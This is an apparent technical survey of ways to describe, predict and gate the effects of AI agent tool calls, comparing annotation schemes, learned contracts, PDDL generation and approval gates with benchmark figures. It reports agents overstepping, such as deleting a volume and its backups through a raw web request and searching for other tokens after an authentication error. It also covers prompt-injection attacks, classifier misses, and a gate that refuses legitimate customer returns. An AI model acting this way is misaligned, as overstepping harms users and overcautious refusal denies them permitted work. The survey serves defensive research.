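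One reviewer pointed out that the server returns the input schema again, and asked what a client should do if this copy differs from the one the agent just used. Under the proposal, a dishonest server can still give false information about a single call as easily as about the whole tool, and the state can still change between the server's answer and the call. A server for databases would have to work out what an arbitrary SQL statement does. Waghmare and Sufi's argument rules provide similar information without a request to the server, but someone other than the tool's developer has to write and maintain them.

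SEP-1913, by contributors from GitHub and OpenAI, would annotate the data instead of the tool. A server could mark a result as private, sensitive or drawn from the open web, and the marks would stay with the data through the session. This addresses the combination problem, because a client could see that a session contained both private data and untrusted text before the agent tried to send anything. SEP-1984 proposes a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft because he couldn't see what a client would do differently with the annotations. The maintainers now ask that question first about any new annotation.

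All three were still drafts in April 2026, when the Model Context Protocol's new interest group on annotations listed them for discussion. The group can recommend changes but not adopt them. None of the three appears in the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October.

They are unlikely to arrive soon. The November roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026), schedules the next revision for 30 March 2027 and doesn't mention the four hints among its priorities. Its item on "primitive annotations" concerns labels for the audience and importance of content, which the maintainers may drop because few developers use them. Proposals outside the priorities wait longer for review, and according to the Model Context Protocol's release schedule, proposals for the March revision must be final by mid-January.

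A developer can put extra fields in the part of a tool definition reserved for custom metadata. A company that runs both the server and the client can use these fields to record preconditions or an undo call, but other companies' clients will ignore fields they don't recognise.

### Comparing hints with a registry

To see how much information the hints carry, Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed rule to convert them into their own classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and compared the results with their registry. Read-only tools get R0. Other tools get R4 if they are open-world. The remaining closed-world tools get R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they aren't. Missing hints take the protocol's defaults.

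They found hints to compare for 481 of the 536 tools. Each row of the table shows how the rule classified the tools with a given registry label.

| Registry label | R0 from hints | R1 from hints | R2 from hints | R3 from hints | R4 from hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 280 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| R1 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| R2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| R3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 32 |
| R4 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 73 |

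The two agree on 363 tools and differ on 118, or 24.5%. Most of the tools they agree on change nothing. Among the 178 tools that the registry places above R0, they agree on 83, or 47%.

Many of the differences between the hints and the registry have no practical consequence, because an agent has to ask for approval before using any tool in R2, R3 or R4. But for 61 tools, the difference determines whether the agent has to ask. Of these, 41 would need approval only under the hints and 20 only under the registry. Ten of those 20 are marked as read-only in the hints but irreversible in the registry.

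The R2 column is empty because the rule never produces that class, so all 13 tools that the registry classifies as compensable appear in other columns. A different rule could assign R2 to some combination of hints, but the assignment would be a guess, because no hint records whether a compensating action exists, what it costs or how long it remains available. The registry's format has optional fields for compensation, undo windows, disclosure and rules about arguments.

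Some of the other differences come from the rule rather than the hints. The rule treats every open-world tool that changes something as irreversible, which explains why 32 of the 39 tools labelled R3 moved up to R4. It also makes the result depend heavily on the open-world hint, the vaguest of the four. Suppose the developer of `hold_seat` marks it non-destructive. If the developer regards the airline as an outside system, the tool is R4 and the agent may call it only with explicit authorisation. A developer who works for the airline might instead regard the seat map as part of its own closed system, which would make the same tool R1 and let the agent call it freely.

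Neither the developers' hints nor the registry's draft labels can be treated as ground truth, because nobody tested what most of the tools do. If Sufi's review was right to move all but one of the R1 tools to classes that require approval, at least 18 of the 41 cases where the hints looked too cautious would disappear. At least eight new cases where the hints are too lax would also appear, because the hints put nine of the R1 tools in R0 or R1.

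### Actions in Cloudflare's framework

A developer who controls the program that runs the agent doesn't need to wait for a common standard. Cloudflare's *Actions* documents a feature of Think, an agent framework from the internet infrastructure company. An ordinary tool in Think has a description, a schema and a function to run. An action can also have an idempotency key, a list of required permissions, a condition for human approval and a risk level. To the model it looks like any other tool. The travel agency could define `book` like this:

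```
const book = action({
  description: "Book a seat that is on hold.",
  inputSchema: z.object({
    holdId: z.string(),
    priceCents: z.number().int().positive(),
  }),
  idempotencyKey: ({ input }) => `hold:${input.holdId}`,
  permissions: ["bookings:create"],
  approval: ({ input }) => input.priceCents > 10000,
  approvalSummary: "Book a flight",
  approvalRisk: "medium",
  execute: async ({ holdId, priceCents }) =>
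    bookSeat(holdId, priceCents),
});
```

Unlike hints, most of these fields are enforced. If the agent lacks the required permission, or a person rejects the request, the function does not run. Permissions are optional, and an agent has all of them unless the developer restricts it. The approval condition can depend on the arguments, so in this example a ticket for 400 needs a person's consent and one for 80 does not.

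Think records each key in a ledger. It writes a "pending" entry before it runs the function and marks the entry as settled when the function succeeds. If another call arrives with the same key, Think returns the stored result without booking again. The key should come from something lasting, such as an order number. The hold's identifier suits `book` because each hold can become only one ticket.

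The ledger may not prevent duplicate actions after a failure or timeout, which is when agents most need it. If the function fails or exceeds its time limit (30 seconds by default), Think deletes the entry so that the agent can try again. But if an airline confirms a purchase after 31 seconds, it has already sold the ticket, and the next attempt may buy another. Cloudflare promises at most one execution only "on the happy path". To cover the other cases, the developer has to send the airline the same key with each attempt, and the airline's server has to recognise the repeat.

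Similarly, if the program crashes halfway, the entry stays pending, and after five minutes a retry may run the function again if the developer supplied a key. Cloudflare treats the key as the developer's assurance that repeating the action is safe. The key also identifies one intended purchase, so a developer who supplies it only for that purpose may accidentally claim that the airline's server can safely handle a repeated request. With these automatic reruns turned off, Think reports an unresolved action instead.

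For approvals that may take days, Think can store the action, end the agent's turn, and run the function when someone approves it. This lengthens the time between checking and acting. If the manager approves the booking 25 hours after the agent held the seat, the hold has lapsed, and only a check inside the function or on the airline's server will detect that.

The definition has no field for effects or for how to undo them. It doesn't connect `book` with `cancel`, and the developer picks the risk level by hand. The manager who receives the request sees the summary, the arguments, the permissions and the risk level, "medium". The manager won't learn that cancelling costs 60 unless the developer wrote that in the summary.

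## Learning action descriptions and predicting effects

Cloudflare's framework leaves developers to describe each action's consequences by hand. A company with thousands of changing tools is unlikely to keep this up. Even ordinary documentation is often missing or outdated, according to *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2025). There are two main ways to automate the work. A program can infer a description of each tool and store it, or a language model can predict the result of each call just before the agent makes it.

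### Inferring contracts with Contract2Tool

In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer use a language model to write a contract for each tool, listing the variables it requires and produces, its risk and its cost. The model is given some combination of the tool's name, description, schema, documentation and execution traces. A trace records one call, including the state before and after it.

A program then translates the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary, so that "event identifier" becomes `event_id`. It also removes duplicates and rejects variables that aren't in the vocabulary. Later programs match names exactly, so without this step, if one contract has `hold_seat` produce a `hold_id` and another has `book` require a `reservation_id`, they can't tell that the first call enables the second.

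Babu and Iyer tested this on 100 invented tools for which they had correct contracts. The table gives averages over several models, and each row adds to the evidence in the row above.

| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Correct risk labels | Entirely correct contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% | 43% |
| Description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% | 44% |
| Schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% | 54% |
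| Documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% | 51% |

Preconditions are easy to identify here, which makes the near-perfect scores less impressive. Each one is a variable that the agent must already have, such as an event identifier, and a schema usually lists it as a required argument. A precondition such as a customer's approval of a purchase is much harder to infer.

The scores for effects fell as the models received more text. In Babu and Iyer's example, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but in the correct contract it produces an event identifier. Both descriptions are reasonable, but only the identifier shows that the agent can now update the event. The risk labels were wrong for a third of the tools even with documentation, which is worrying because these labels are the part of the contract closest to a statement about reversibility.

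Traces helped with effects. With both traces and documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on preconditions and 0.98 on effects, and 77% of its contracts were entirely correct.

### Showing the agent only the next tool

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) introduces causal minimal tool filtering, which uses these contracts. An agent that sees 100 tools may pick one that is related to the task but wrong for the current step, so the filter shows the agent only the tool it needs next.

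Let *s* be the set of variables the agent has and *g* the set it needs. Tool *i* requires the variables *R*ᵢ and produces *E*ᵢ. The agent can use it if *R*ᵢ ⊆ *s*, and the state then becomes

*s*′ = *s* ∪ *E*ᵢ

The filter searches for the shortest sequence of tools that leads to a state containing *g*, and shows the agent the first tool in that sequence. After each call it searches again.

Suppose a customer of our travel agency asks for a flight, and four of the agency's tools have these contracts.

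| Tool | Requires | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| `search_flights` | route, date | flight_id |
| `hold_seat` | flight_id | hold_id |
| `book` | hold_id | booking_id |
| `email_customer` | customer_id | message_sent |

The agent starts with the route, the date and the customer's identifier, and its goal is to get a booking identifier. The filter shows it only `search_flights`, then only `hold_seat`, then only `book`. The agent could otherwise call `email_customer` at any time, but the filter hides that tool because it doesn't lead to the goal.

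In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer ran four models on 102 simulated tasks involving calendars, email and files. Opus 4.8 produced the learned contracts from both documentation and traces.

| Tools the agent sees | Task success | Wrong-tool calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.775 | 1.461 | 26,172 |
| Five that match the request's keywords | 0.620 | 2.265 | 4,482 |
| All whose required variables are available | 0.620 | 2.196 | 4,648 |
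| The next one, from hand-written contracts | 0.990 | 0.010 | 2,532 |
| The next one, from learned contracts | 0.980 | 0.020 | 2,528 |

The gap between learned and hand-written contracts is about four runs out of 408, all with Claude 3.5 Haiku. (Babu and Iyer left out a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, which failed nearly every task even with hand-written contracts.) Having fewer tools to choose from doesn't explain the gain, since the two simpler filters did worse than no filter. But when the model sees only one tool, the search program has already chosen the action and the model just fills in the arguments, so the high success rate mainly shows that the program found the right sequence of actions.

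This makes the method sensitive to small errors in the contracts. In a separate test over 283 steps, the filter used contracts that Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation. It showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps, a wrong tool in 8.1% and no tool in 7.8%. Tasks averaged about 2.8 steps, so if these errors were spread evenly, only about 62% of tasks would avoid them, which is lower than the success rate of agents that saw every tool.

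Contracts based on traces showed the right tool at every step. However, most of the traces came from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks, so they were almost certain to include the variables those tasks needed. A company's logs might leave out variables that its tasks need.

The filter also needs the correct goal. A request to "take care of this email" could mean answering it or deleting it, and the filter will find an efficient path to either. In *GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026), a model proposes several goals with confidence scores. If the best score is low or close to the next one, the agent's only available tool is one for asking the user. Across 120 simulated tasks and seven models, this cut the rate at which agents pursued the wrong goal from 19.4% to 2.5%.

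Another weakness is that, without a delete list, nothing is ever removed from the state *s*. If the hold on seat 14C lapses overnight, `hold_id` remains in *s* and the filter still offers `book`. `hold_id` also remains after a booking uses the hold.

### What traces reveal about preconditions

Successful calls show effects fairly directly, but they only narrow down the preconditions. If action *a* succeeded in states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then

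pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*₁ ∩ *s*₂ ∩ … ∩ *s*ₙ

Suppose the agency has logs of 1,000 successful bookings, all made during office hours by customers with a verified address. The agency can't tell from these logs whether the airline requires either condition. A single successful booking at midnight would show that office hours aren't required. If a call fails in state *s* because a precondition is missing, the agency learns that pre(*a*) ⊄ *s*. If *s* differs from the successful states only in the customer's balance, the balance is the likely cause.

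Babu and Iyer's method can use failed traces, but their experiments relied mainly on successful ones. Documentation is not a very good substitute for failed traces. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), simulated tools built from documentation alone returned generic error messages, while those built from the observed behaviour of real tools came much closer to the originals. Even a complete set of failures would not reveal authority preconditions, because unapproved calls usually succeed.

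The simulated tools in *Contract2Tool* also had no permission errors, rate limits or unplanned side effects. The method assumes that someone has already defined the vocabulary, which is a lot of work for thousands of tools from different companies.

### Language models that write PDDL

Unlike these contracts, a PDDL description can include the facts that an action makes false. A PDDL task has a domain file, which defines the actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, but the plan may fail if either file is inaccurate.

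The benchmark *Text2World* (2025) measures whether generated domain files are valid and how closely their parts match a reference. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark's 103 domains to test a system in which one model looks up missing details on the web, another writes the file, and two more test it by running it. With GPT-4.1-mini, the share of valid files rose from 45.5% for a single attempt to 93.1% with the system. The F1 score rose from 33.9% to 63.7% for preconditions and from 34.9% to 68.2% for effects.

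Most of this gain seems to come from producing more valid files rather than more accurate ones, because the scores appear to count an invalid file as zero. Dividing by the share of valid files gives a precondition accuracy of about 75% for the single attempt and 68% for the full system, while effect accuracy falls from about 77% to 73%. The full system's accuracy may be lower because the additional files were harder to write, but roughly three in ten preconditions in its valid files still didn't match.

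*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested the plans instead of the files. The agent received a short description of each task and the names of the actions, and had to infer their preconditions and effects. It could run a syntax checker and a planner, and ask another model to review the resulting plan. The table shows the outcomes for 106 problems, all run with DeepSeek v4 Flash.

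| Method | No valid files | No plan found | Plan failed | Plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan review | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| NL2Plan (earlier method) | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| VML_PDDL (earlier method) | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| The model writes the plan itself, reasoning step by step | – | – | 27 | 79 |

The earlier PDDL methods did worse than asking the model for a plan directly. PDDLCoder did better, largely because of the plan review. In one puzzle, a robot sorts rings on pegs, and models often didn't account for the rule that it can't take a ring from underneath another. PDDLCoder's success rate on that puzzle was 93.3% with the review and 40% without it.

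The results also depend heavily on the model. With PDDLCoder, GLM 4.7 Flash solved one of the 106 problems and Llama 4 Scout solved none, mostly because they couldn't write valid files. Laule and colleagues ran each configuration once and used only open-weight models. In *AlgoPilot* (2026), Qwen3-Coder's accuracy on PDDL tasks was below 8%, mainly because it wrote Python instead of PDDL.

#### Errors that a planner can and can't reveal

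*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists typical mistakes in generated domain files, including undefined types, missing parameters, arguments in the wrong order, and two names for one fact, such as `tile-clear` and `tile-free`. Babu and Iyer's fixed vocabulary prevents such duplicate names. If `hold_seat` adds held(14C) but `book` requires reserved(14C), the planner will find no way to book a seat, so the developer will at least know that something is wrong.

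A missing precondition or delete effect is more dangerous because the planner still returns a plan. For example, if the description of `book` doesn't delete the hold, a plan can use the same hold twice. The problem file can be wrong in the same way. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos et al., 2026) found that files which passed every automatic check often differed from the reference, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. A file that differs isn't always wrong, since a task may have several good encodings. A correct file can also go out of date. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), nearly all of one cautious method's failures with DeepSeek-Flash occurred because the model had left the agent's old location in the file.

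How well a model describes actions also depends on the language it writes in. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks with up to 100 actions, some of which could run at the same time. When the models wrote PDDL2.1, which can express durations, the files contained only about 10% of the dependencies between actions and 1% of the goals, and 5% of the plans were correct on average. When they wrote constraints for CP-SAT, a general scheduling program, 94% of the plans were correct on average. A CP-SAT constraint can state directly that chopping comes before frying. In PDDL2.1, the models had to express that order through a fact that one action adds and the other requires, and they often failed to keep the two consistent.

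### Predicting the result of a call

A language model can also predict what a call will do without a formal description. An early example is ToolEmu, from *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023) by Ruan, Dong and colleagues. They used GPT-4 to simulate 36 sets of tools, so that they could test agents on dangerous tasks without running the real tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would also be failures in the real world.

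ToolEmu was for testing agents before deployment. Later systems predict the effects of actions while the agent works, partly to avoid irreversible mistakes, as *WebSynthesis* (2025) explains. The agent proposes several actions, a "world model" predicts the result of each, and the agent takes the one with the best predicted result. WebDreamer, a 2025 system of this type, raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on a set of web tasks from 26% to 37%.

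World models for the web usually predict the next page, which is the site's reply to an action rather than the action's effect. *DynaWeb* (2026), for example, prompts its model for the expected changes and then a text outline of the page.

#### Correct replies with the wrong state

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of replies and effects separately in *EnvSimBench*. They gave seven models more information than an agent usually has: the full state before a call, the call itself and the tool's source code. The models had to predict the reply and every change to the state. The table shows the range of results across the seven models on a set of 1,300 calls, with 100 for each number of state changes from 0 to 12.

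| Changes to the state | Correct prediction of the new state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

Even the simplified `book(14C)` makes three changes: it removes the hold, adds a booking and lowers the balance. For calls with three changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the reply exactly every time but never predicted the new state exactly. An agent that judged such a prediction by its reply would not notice the error. The high scores in the first row mean little, since a model that always predicted no change would get 100% there.

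However, the scoring is strict because a prediction must match the new state exactly, including any times the tool reads from a clock. In one example, completing a task records the time to a hundredth of a second, which no model could predict. Some failures therefore have nothing to do with understanding the tool, but others clearly do. When a call added three wildlife sightings, four models predicted that the tool would reject them, either as duplicates less than a minute apart or for invalid latitudes. The sightings were more than 11 days apart, and their latitudes were valid. These predictions relied on preconditions that seemed plausible for such a tool but were not in its code.

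Reasoning before answering made little difference. In the original set of 400 calls, the models predicted 10–23% of the state changes correctly without it and 19–25% with it.

A rough prediction can still be useful. In *Gecko* (2026), a model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It recognised 96.7% of the successes from real tool replies and 91.3% from simulated ones, and it recognised failures equally well from both.

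#### Why simulation helps agents

Agents do better with predictions even though the predictions are often wrong. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, to study why. A planner can compute the best action at every point in the game, so they could grade each choice exactly. They gave three open models four candidate actions, each with a note, and one of the actions was impossible.

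True descriptions of what each action would do raised the share of best choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, while the models' own predictions changed that share by between −1.2 and +0.1 points. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. The two larger models made this mistake for about a quarter of them, but the impossible actions they spotted were mostly ones they would have avoided anyway. Predictions from a stronger model raised Llama's share of best choices by 5 points.

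Over whole games the picture was different. The table shows how often Qwen3.8-27B completed 134 games with various notes.

| Note about each candidate action | Games completed |
|---|---|
| None | 81.3% |
| The model's prediction | 90.3% |
| The true result | 88.8% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 87.3% |
| Predictions attached to the wrong actions | 76.1% |

The predictions helped as much as the truth, although when the agent followed a prediction that the object it wanted was in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time. Just reminding the agent of what it had seen gave two thirds of the benefit. Chen and Chen conclude that writing a prediction mainly helps the agent use what it already knows when it chooses an action, which matters more as the history gets longer.

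WebDreamer's improvement may have the same cause, so it isn't good evidence that the model can foresee effects. This matters for safety because a reminder can keep an agent from searching the same shelf twice, but it doesn't help with a backup the agent doesn't know about. The game is also a lenient test, since a mistake usually wastes only a step or two.

Chen and Chen also had the models check an action's preconditions before predicting its result. Llama then predicted success for only 32% of the impossible actions, but it also rejected a quarter of the possible ones, and its choices didn't improve.

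### Stored descriptions compared with predictions

A stored description is much easier to inspect than a prediction. A developer can read and correct the entry for `book` once, then see what changed when the airline releases a new version. A prediction is new text for each call, so someone would have to check it while the agent waits. But a mistake in a stored description affects every call until someone notices it, as the contracts that hid the right tool show.

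Predictions cover more than descriptions do, because a language model can make some prediction about any named tool and may include effects that the developer's vocabulary has no word for. But a model that invents a rule about latitudes may also invent a side effect, and if the same model chose the action, its prediction may add no new information. Predictions also require at least one extra model call for each candidate action, while a program has to infer a description only once per version of a tool.

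To combine the approaches, a model could predict a tool's effects, and a program could then run the tool on test data and store only the effects that occur. However, such tests can miss effects that their data doesn't trigger. In the PocketOS case, a test that deleted a volume without backups would have missed the worst effect, the loss of the backups.

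## Checking an action before it runs

A gate is a check that approves a tool call, blocks it or refers it to a person before it runs. It can use stored descriptions, predictions or both. When the travel agency's agent proposes `book(14C)`, a full gate would read the description of `book` and ground it in the current state, for example by confirming that the hold is still live and that cancelling still costs 60. It would turn the result into a score or a class, and a policy would then decide whether to run the call, refuse it or ask a person. If the policy is separate from the scoring, the agency can become more or less cautious without rewriting any descriptions.

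A gate can stop only calls that pass through it in a form it can interpret. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with a raw web request, so a gate that looked up Railway's tools by name would have missed it.

### How POLAR scores a call

POLAR, which Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, is a gate based on reversibility. Someone first writes an ontology for the domain, which uses five relations to record what could undo the effects of each tool that changes something. The person writing it also gives each relation a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how confident they are in it. The examples in the table are from our travel agency, except for the bags and the voucher.

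| Relation | Meaning | Score of the step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool reverses this one exactly | *w* | `hold_seat`, reversed by `release_seat` |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the number of bags on a reservation |
| Compensation | Another tool makes up for this one but leaves a named loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | `book`, followed by `cancel` |
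| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 | Spending a single-use voucher |
| External side effect | The tool sends something outside the system | 0 | `email_customer` |

The ontology stays fixed while the agent works. POLAR combines it with a state projection, a list of current facts such as the number of bags on a given reservation. POLAR rebuilds this list at every turn from the database and the record of executed calls, so the agent's mistaken beliefs about the state can't affect the list.

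When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR goes through them from last to first and looks up what could undo each one. It assembles the undo steps into a candidate sequence π, checking any conditions against the state projection. If a call has no usable undo step, the search stops and reports why. Otherwise the sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

score(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

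where φ(*u*) is the step's score from the table. The sequence passes if its score is at least 0.80. If several pass, POLAR picks the one with the smallest total loss.

Suppose a customer wants seat 14C and asks the agency to hold 14D for a friend. The agent proposes `book(14C)` and `hold_seat(14D)`. The ontology's author is certain that `release_seat` reverses a hold, so that step scores 1. The author is 95% confident that `cancel` compensates for a booking, and sets the loss to the share of the price that the customer forfeits, 60/400 = 0.15. That step scores

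0.95 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.8075

The minimum of 1 and 0.8075 is 0.8075, so both calls pass. If the fee rose to 80, the loss would be 0.20 and the score would be 0.76, so POLAR would block both calls. If the agent also proposed an email to the customer, the score would be 0.

The example shows two weaknesses of the score. Booking ten seats scores the same 0.8075 as booking one, although the customer could lose 600, because taking a minimum doesn't add up the losses. The score also mixes doubt with loss. A step scores 0.81 whether the author is certain of a 19% loss or 81% sure of no loss, and the two cases seem to call for different responses.

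A small change in the threshold can change which plans POLAR approves. In one analysis, the 979 approved plans had only four different scores (1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81), and the lowest-scoring group, about a tenth of the plans, passed by 0.01. POLAR also doesn't simulate the full state after the proposed calls or try out the undo sequence. Kang and colleagues therefore describe the sequence as a hypothesis that people can inspect, not as proof that recovery would work.

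A separate policy determines what happens to a call that fails the check. The veto policy replaces the call with a refusal, the advisory policy only logs it, and the escalation policy prompts the user to confirm it. The escalation policy first searches the user's last three messages for words of consent such as "ok" and "sure", so it would apparently treat "OK, what would that cost?" as consent. Kang and colleagues report comparative results only for the veto policy, because their surviving records for the other two conflict.

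### POLAR's results on customer-service tasks

Kang and colleagues tested the veto policy on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Six models each attempted 50 tasks per domain three times. The table shows the mean task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, without and with POLAR.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
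| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

Reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, but five of the six lost reward on retail tasks, where the two strongest models lost about half of theirs. Those two also scored lower on airline tasks, which is discouraging for using such a gate with a current frontier model.

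Some of the gains are less certain than they appear, because the averages exclude runs that ended in an error, and the number of errors differed with and without the gate. When Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs that finished both with and without the gate, Gemini's gain on airline tasks fell to 0.067, with a confidence interval that included zero, and Llama's gain on retail tasks disappeared.

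The retail losses probably occurred because POLAR blocked actions that customers wanted. The retail calls it blocked most often were returns and exchanges of delivered items, which the ontology marks as external side effects. A customer's request to return an item is legitimate even if the return is hard to reverse.

An ablation, a test with parts of the system removed, suggests that the airline gains come from blocking changes rather than from searching for an inverse. Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to the first relation, exact inverses. The airline ontology contains none, since rebooking a cancelled flight creates a reservation with a new number. The restricted version therefore could not approve any change and behaved much like a blanket veto. It raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests.

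The airline results give no evidence that the search helps. They also don't show that it is useless, because the confidence intervals overlap and each version had its own baseline runs. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes can score better when something stops it from changing anything, particularly if the right outcome is to leave the reservation alone.

Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, but nobody labelled them as harmful or legitimate, so we can't tell how many of the refusals prevented harm. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that POLAR is safer than a trivial rule that blocks changes.

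### A replay of recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi looked more directly at harmful actions. They used 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to work out where different gates would have stopped to ask for approval. Of these runs, 1,209 were benign. In the other 949, from the security benchmark AgentDojo, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

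Their own gate uses the R0 to R4 classes and tracks the session. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. The table compares this gate with simpler rules. An approval point is a call that would need approval before it runs.

| Rule | Harmful actions covered, of 29 | Approval points in benign runs |
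|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-tracking gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same gate, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The fourth row shows that the whole gain, 11 more harmful actions covered with only nine more approval points, came from treating a web visit as a possible disclosure. This is sound because an agent can put a passport number into the address of a page it requests, which the site's owner can then read. But it has little to do with grading how hard an action is to undo. An earlier version that put every web visit in the irreversible class also covered all 29 actions, with 1,911 approval points, so a developer could get most of the benefit by adding web visits to the list of writes.

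The total increase in approval points was small, but the change varied by kind of work. In the benign runs that involved Slack, a workplace messaging service, approval points rose from 34 to 47. They fell from 28 to 24 in office tasks and didn't change in the airline, retail and telecom runs. All 11 additional harmful actions were also in the Slack runs.

Copying files in advance removed only one approval point from the benign runs. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions for a private copy that the agent could restore, but 14 of those were in attacked runs.

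The replay can show only where a gate would have prompted a person, not what the person would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

### Severity, authorisation and intent

Waghmare and Sufi write that reversibility should not replace judgements about severity or authorisation. The travel agency's agent might make some calls that show why.

| Call | Can the agency undo it? | Harm if it is a mistake | Did anyone ask for it? | Sensible decision |
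|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a customer the gate number | No | Slight | Yes | Approve |
| Hold every free seat on a flight | Yes | Serious, as nobody else can buy a ticket | No | Block |
| Delete a customer's account | No | Serious | Yes, the customer | Approve after checking identity |
| Delete a customer's account | No | Serious | Unclear, as a manager said "tidy up the records" | Ask |

A gate that checked only reversibility would get the first two rows backwards. It would also treat the last two the same, even though the difference between them is the most important fact about either call.

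A deployed gate shows how hard that difference is to judge. *Auto mode* in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces most requests for approval with a language-model classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project skip the classifier, and users can review those edits through version control. For other calls, the classifier applies more than 20 rules about what to block, including irreversible deletion, weakening security and sending data outside, and then considers whether the user authorised the action. In one incident that it should block, which closely resembles the PocketOS case, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

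The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the identifier or made it up.

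In tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier counted this as consent to overwrite the code's history. A better description of the action's effects would not have corrected that mistake.

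Whether a command is safe can also depend on the current state. A hard reset in Git discards any changes the programmer hasn't committed, so it is harmless when there are none. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later improvement that gives the classifier the repository's status before it classifies such a command.

#### Three decisions instead of two

Many gates sort calls into safe and unsafe, which leaves no separate answer for a call that would be fine if the user wanted it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to choose between executing a call, asking the user and refusing. It produces a probability for each decision, *p*_E, *p*_A and *p*_R. If refusal is the most probable, the gate refuses. Otherwise it executes the call only if

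*p*_E / (*p*_E + *p*_A) ≥ τ

and asks if not. Suppose the probabilities are 0.55 for executing, 0.35 for asking and 0.10 for refusing. The ratio is 0.55/0.90, or about 0.61. The best balance between the two kinds of error was at a τ of 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing service, so the gate would ask in the first and execute in the second. A company can change τ without retraining the model, and the change never turns a refusal into an approval.

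On the test set, the model asked about 5.1% of the calls it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7's rates were 13.5% and 14.8%. This comparison favours the trained model, which had learned from thousands of examples labelled by the same rules. The trained model's error rates rose to 16.5% and 7.7% on an email service it hadn't trained on.

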